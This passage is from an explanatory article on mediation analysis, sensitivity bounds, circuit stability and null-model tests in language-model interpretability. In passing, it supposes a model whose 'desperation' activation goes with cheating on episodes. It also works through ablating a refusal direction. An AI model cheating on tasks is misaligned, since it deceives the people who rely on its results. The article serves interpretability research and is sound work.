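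They then looked for logic gates that could describe the neurons in each circuit. A neuron often fits more than one gate. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations.

Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry their intermediate variables. They found 159 ways to match variables to neurons that reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. They matched variables only to groups of neurons and did not use flexible alignment maps, which make false matches even easier to find.

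These counts are higher than the number of real alternatives. A circuit can keep working after someone adds a neuron it doesn't need, so some of the 85 may contain others. Running a circuit alone also tests only what it can do, which may differ from what it contributes in the full network. Two circuits might both be in use, like two inputs to an OR gate. However, the two algorithms passed a stricter test, and Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

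It isn't clear how these results extend to language models. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. But training one network to compute several gates lowered the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns far more tasks than that.

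The NIE of a given neuron isn't ambiguous in this way, because copying that neuron's activation from one run to another must have the same effect under every account of the XOR network. The accounts differ on what the neuron computes and whether it belongs in the explanation.

### Concepts that always vary together

A short calculation shows why swaps can't correct a wrong label when two concepts always vary together. Suppose every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. Write an activation as

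m + s·u + t·r

where m is an average, u is the direction for sentiment, and r is the direction for topic. Let s be 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and t be 1 for films and −1 for restaurants. Since s always equals t, the two kinds of review differ by 2(u + r). The same data would result if u were the whole sum and r were zero, or the reverse. Probes, average differences and swaps all depend on the sum here, so they can't assign it to either concept, and more reviews of the same two kinds won't help.

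*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also concludes that different combinations of concepts can produce the same difference vector, so the vector alone doesn't determine what steering with it will do.

Adding positive restaurant reviews would separate sentiment from topic. They differ from positive film reviews only in topic, by 2r, and from negative restaurant reviews only in sentiment, by 2u. Negative film reviews would then test the formula, which predicts their average activation from the other three groups. If the prediction fails, the model doesn't simply add the two concepts.

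A few exceptions in the data can't separate the two directions unless the method uses them. If topic matches sentiment in 90 percent of reviews, and both sentiments are equally common, the average positive review minus the average negative one is 2u + 1.6r, which still mixes sentiment with topic. The researcher has to balance the four combinations of topic and sentiment or fit both labels at once. Joshi and colleagues describe an alternative, the sparse shift autoencoder, which needs no labels and learns from pairs of texts that differ in unknown ways. If the pairs are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that change, apart from their order and scale.

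The dispute over the "desperation" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is similar. People who feel desperate usually have few options left, so the vector could represent either the emotion or the situation. Texts in which someone with few options stays calm, or someone with many options panics, could separate the two, as the unannounced maze runs helped separate a good outcome from the expectation of one.

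## Sensitivity analysis for mediation claims

When researchers can't find data that separate rival explanations, they can still work out how badly an assumption would have to fail to change their conclusion. This is called a sensitivity analysis, and the smallest failure that would overturn the conclusion is called the breakdown value. Readers who doubt the assumption can then judge whether a failure of that size is plausible.

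### How strong a hidden common cause would have to be

Imai and colleagues developed a widely used method for studies of people and applied it to the Klan rally experiment, where a hidden factor could have affected both the students' concern for public order and their tolerance. Let T be 1 for the public-order newscast and 0 for the free-speech one, M the importance a student gives to public order, and Y the student's tolerance. The method assumes two linear equations:

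M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃

The terms ε₂ and ε₃ stand for everything else that affects M and Y. The newscast changes M by β₂, and each unit of M changes Y by γ, so the mediated effect is β₂γ. A hidden factor that affects both M and Y makes ε₂ and ε₃ correlated. Their correlation, ρ, is the sensitivity parameter, and it is zero if sequential ignorability holds. For any assumed ρ between −1 and 1, the mediated effect is

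(β₂σ₁/σ₂) · [ρ̃ − ρ·√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Everything here except ρ comes from the data. Among students who watched the same newscast, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of tolerance and concern for order, and ρ̃ is the correlation between the two. The effect is zero exactly when ρ = ρ̃, because the hidden factor then accounts for the whole correlation, with none left to attribute to M.

In this experiment β₂ is 0.674, σ₁ about 1.98, σ₂ about 1.77 and ρ̃ about −0.68, which gives:

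| Assumed ρ | Mediated effect on tolerance |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.69 |
| 0 | −0.51 |
| −0.3 | −0.34 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 |
| −0.68 | 0 |

The breakdown value of ρ is therefore −0.68, but the 95 percent confidence interval already includes zero at ρ = −0.49. Imai and colleagues show that ρ² equals the share of the leftover variation in M that the hidden factor explains, multiplied by the share it explains in Y. A factor that explained 68 percent of each and pushed M and Y in opposite directions would cancel the estimate.

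The direction of the confounding matters as much as its strength. If the hidden factor is conservatism, which may raise both variables, ρ is positive and the true effect is larger than the estimate. Imai and colleagues also prove that, in this model, the data contain no information about ρ. Without a limit on ρ, the mediated effect could be any number, so researchers have to use their knowledge of the subject to set one.

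A bias formula that VanderWeele published in 2010 describes the hidden cause more concretely. Bo and Hu (2026), in *MediPFN*, a method for estimating mediated effects, state it for a cause U that a person either has or lacks and that the treatment doesn't affect:

true NIE − estimated NIE = average of G(m) × D(m)

Among people with mediator value m, G(m) is the difference in average outcome between treated people with U and treated people without it, and D(m) is the share of treated people who have U minus the share of untreated people who have it. The average runs over the mediator values that occur without treatment. Randomization makes U equally common in the two groups as a whole, but not among people with the same mediator value. For instance, if a treatment makes adherence easier, untreated patients who adhere are more likely than treated patients who adhere to be unusually careful,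 and careful people may do better for other reasons too.

If G(m) never exceeds G in size and D(m) never exceeds D, the bias is at most G × D. Bo and Hu illustrate this with simulated data, where they know the hidden cause. Their interval for the NIE runs from 0.924 to 1.858. With G = 1.563 and D = 0.213, the bias is at most about 0.33, so the interval widens to between 0.592 and 2.191. It would include zero only if G × D reached 0.924. With D still at 0.213, the hidden cause would have to change the outcome by about 4.3, nearly three times its actual effect. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* uses the same kind of product in a real study, where the researchers have to propose plausible values.

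### Bounds that use the spread of the data

Plausible values of G are hard to choose when the outcome is a score with no natural unit. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, calibrate the bound against the variation that remains in the outcome. In each treatment group, they limit the bias to

σ·√(k(r − 1))

Here σ is the outcome's standard deviation among treated people who have the same mediator value and were about equally likely to have it under each treatment. The researcher chooses k, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the largest share of the remaining variance the hidden cause could explain. The researcher also chooses r, which limits how much more common any level of that cause can be among people with a given mediator value than among comparable people in their group. If r is 1, there is no confounding.

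Ohnishi and Li applied the bound to an experiment with 265 people that tested whether news about immigration raises perceived harm by provoking negative feelings. The estimated indirect effect was 0.59 on a scale from 2 to 8, and σ averaged 1.47. With k = 0.25 and r = 1.1, the bias from the two groups combined could be as large as about 2 × 1.47 × √(0.25 × 0.1), or 0.46, so the lower bound stays above zero. By the same rough calculation, it reaches zero at an r of about 1.16. At r = 1.25, the lower bound was below zero for every k they tried.

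This result is fragile, but the bound describes the worst case, in which the biases in both groups are as large as possible and work in the same direction. If the bound reaches zero, the data and the chosen limits can't exclude a null effect. The ρ method gives a single breakdown value partly because it assumes linear equations and one correlation for everyone, assumptions this bound doesn't require.

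### Which parameters a network needs

Researchers can use these tools directly on a network when they estimate mediation from naturally varying activations. Suppose they record a model's desperation signal and whether the model cheats across many episodes. Harder tasks might both raise the signal and make cheating more likely, and ρ or G × D would describe how strong that influence must be to explain the result.

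The ρ method and the bias formula both assume that the treatment doesn't affect the hidden cause. A prompt affects nearly every activation, so an earlier component that influences both the mediator and the output violates this assumption. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, lists extensions for hidden causes of this kind. Researchers with access to the activations can instead patch the mediator, which removes the confounding.

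Patching and ablation depend on other assumptions, so a sensitivity analysis for them needs other parameters:

| Parameter | What to vary | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | Multiples of the shift between real prompts | The effect appears only beyond the natural shift |
| Ablation value | Zero, an average, values from several other prompts | Only zero ablation has an effect |
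| Corrupted prompts | Several ways of changing the prompt | The effect depends on one kind of corruption |
| Layer and position | Neighboring layers and tokens | The effect appears only just before the output |
| Output measure | Logit difference, changed predictions, whole responses | The logit difference moves but predictions don't change |
| Side effects | Matched random edits, unrelated tasks | Random edits do as much as the chosen one |

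The size of an edit and its side effects can each be measured on a scale, so each can have a breakdown value. Ablation values and sets of corrupted prompts have no such scale, so researchers can only report the range of results across reasonable options. For prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose using the interaction as a warning that a result depends on the choice. Testing every combination of three settings for all six parameters would take 729 experiments. Changing one parameter at a time takes 13, but misses effects that appear only when several parameters change together.

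### How much circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits depend on such choices. It studies indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits are sets of edges, or connections between components. In GPT-2 small, the paper measures each edge's indirect effect exactly for each prompt pair. The effect's standard deviation across pairs was often about half its average. Fast gradient-based estimates, which make searches practical in larger models, often had standard deviations above their averages.

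An edge may matter more on some prompts than on others, so this variation isn't necessarily error. An average also varies much less than a single measurement. Over 100 prompt pairs, a standard deviation of half the average gives a standard error of only 5 percent of the average. But when researchers select edges for a circuit, a small difference in score determines whether an edge is included. A claim about one component's average effect can therefore be much more secure than a claim about which components form the circuit.

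To measure how unstable whole circuits are, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one, sampling prompts with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. They scored the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.561 across models and tasks, which means that two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14. It was 0.790 when they generated new prompts of the same kind and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. Newly generated prompts test more directly how a circuit varies between samples, so resampling may make circuits look less stable than they are.

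Changing the search settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations in the instruction-tuned Llama model, varying the gradient method, the way they combined scores across prompts, and the replacement activation. On the greater-than task, one configuration produced a circuit of 10 edges and another a circuit of 28, with only three edges in common. The two circuits still reproduced the behavior about equally well, each giving a different answer from the full model on only about 20 percent of inputs.

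On indirect object identification, two of the circuits had only one edge in common. That comparison is weaker evidence about good circuits, because every circuit for this task disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of inputs. In GPT-2 small, the circuits also changed with the amount of random noise used to corrupt the prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets for calling a circuit stable. The threshold treats all edges equally, so a circuit could fail it even if its core edges stay the same and only peripheral ones change.

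### A worked example with side effects

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model refuses 70 percent of harmful requests and no harmless ones. Removing a direction lowers refusals of harmful requests to 40 percent, and the model still refuses no harmless ones, so the effect of harmfulness on refusal falls by 0.30. The researchers also remove 20 random directions, matched for the size of the edit, and the refusal rate changes by at most 0.10 in either direction. The observed reduction has two parts:

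0.30 = mediated part + side effects

If side effects are no larger than the largest random change, they lie between −0.10 and 0.10. Subtracting them from the total reduction of 0.30 leaves a mediated part between 0.20 and 0.40. The claim that the direction mediates some of the refusals fails only if side effects reach 0.30, three times the largest random change. Stronger claims fail at smaller side effects. For example, the claim that it mediates a reduction of at least 0.15 fails once side effects exceed 0.15.

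Sampling error widens the range. With 500 requests in each condition, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 0.24 to 0.36, so the mediated part lies between 0.14 and 0.46, and the breakdown value falls to 0.24. But some of the 0.10 is probably noise, because even if 20 removals had no effect, the largest measured change among them would typically be about 0.06 from sampling error alone.

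The calculation covers only side effects, not backups that would make the removal understate the direction's role.

### Whether random directions give a fair bound

Random removals give a reasonable bound on side effects if those effects come from general disruption that depends mainly on how far an edit moves the activation. The random removals must then move the activation as far as the edit being tested does.

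Removing the chosen direction may cause damage that random removals of equal size do not. The chosen direction might overlap with one the model uses to recognize that a text is a request. A random direction overlaps only slightly with any such direction, so 20 random removals could all miss this side effect. Selection can also inflate the measured effect, so researchers who tried 50 directions and kept the one with the largest effect should compare that effect with the largest effects in random sets of 50 directions.

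Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the side effects of random edits bound those of a chosen edit, but the BERT experiments suggest that this bound can be much too low. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased dependency labels, mean projection lowered word-prediction accuracy by 7.3 points more than LEACE did, although probes scored the same after both. If both methods removed the same information, the difference must come from side effects, which must exceed 3.6 points for at least one method. The corresponding random removals lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but those edits may have been smaller, which could explain part of the gap.

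Removing directions for unrelated concepts that vary as much as the chosen one would give a better bound. If those removals changed refusals by up to 0.25, the mediated part in the example could be from 0.05 to 0.55, and the claim would be close to failing.

### Tests against null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because those analyses didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, describes similar results from neural networks with random weights and proposes a general test:

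1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained model and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy or the effect of a patch.
2. Build B null models that lack the mechanism in question, for instance by randomizing the weights.
3. Apply the same method to each null model.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of null models that score at least as high)/(B + 1).

Twenty null models are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

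The paper tests three kinds of published probing results, using 100 null models for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews, trained on 1,000 sentences, beat guessing at every layer of BERT. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on BERT models with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random models only at the middle layers.

In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The null models kept the trained token vectors and randomized the layers after them. A probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38 percent. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than this.

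Despite these results, BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment and parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it. Comparing the trained layers with random ones therefore shows how much the trained layers add, which a comparison with guessing can't show.

For mediation, the choice of null model matters more than the p-value. A fully random network can't perform the task, so nearly any patching effect in the trained model may look exceptional by comparison. A stricter null keeps the behavior intact and randomizes only the part under study. Makelov and colleagues used a random MLP in GPT-2 small as such a null, and the effect of the real MLP's direction did not stand out against it.

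The same formula gives p = 1/21 for the refusal direction in the worked example, because its effect exceeded those of all 20 random changes. This means the direction is unusual compared with random ones, but it doesn't put a limit on the direction's side effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise accepts that patching determines the value of a component's indirect effect, but not that the mechanism is located in that component, since several pathways may each be enough to produce the behavior.

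### Adoption in interpretability

Formal sensitivity analysis is still rare in interpretability. Medical and social researchers can run the ρ analysis with the R package *mediation* and VanderWeele's methods with *CMAverse*, but activation patching has no comparable standard tool. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers seldom report circuits with any measure of uncertainty or stability. Researchers also often skip the earlier step of stating their identification assumptions. None of the ten prominent papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section on them.

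Many papers include pieces of such an analysis, such as random controls, several kinds of ablation, or a sweep over layers. They usually present these as checks that the result passed, without stating how large a failure would overturn the result. The extra work is a weak reason for leaving this out, since random rotations of the residual stream or shuffled labels require no retraining, and a researcher who has already run random removals has the numbers for a calculation like the one for refusal.
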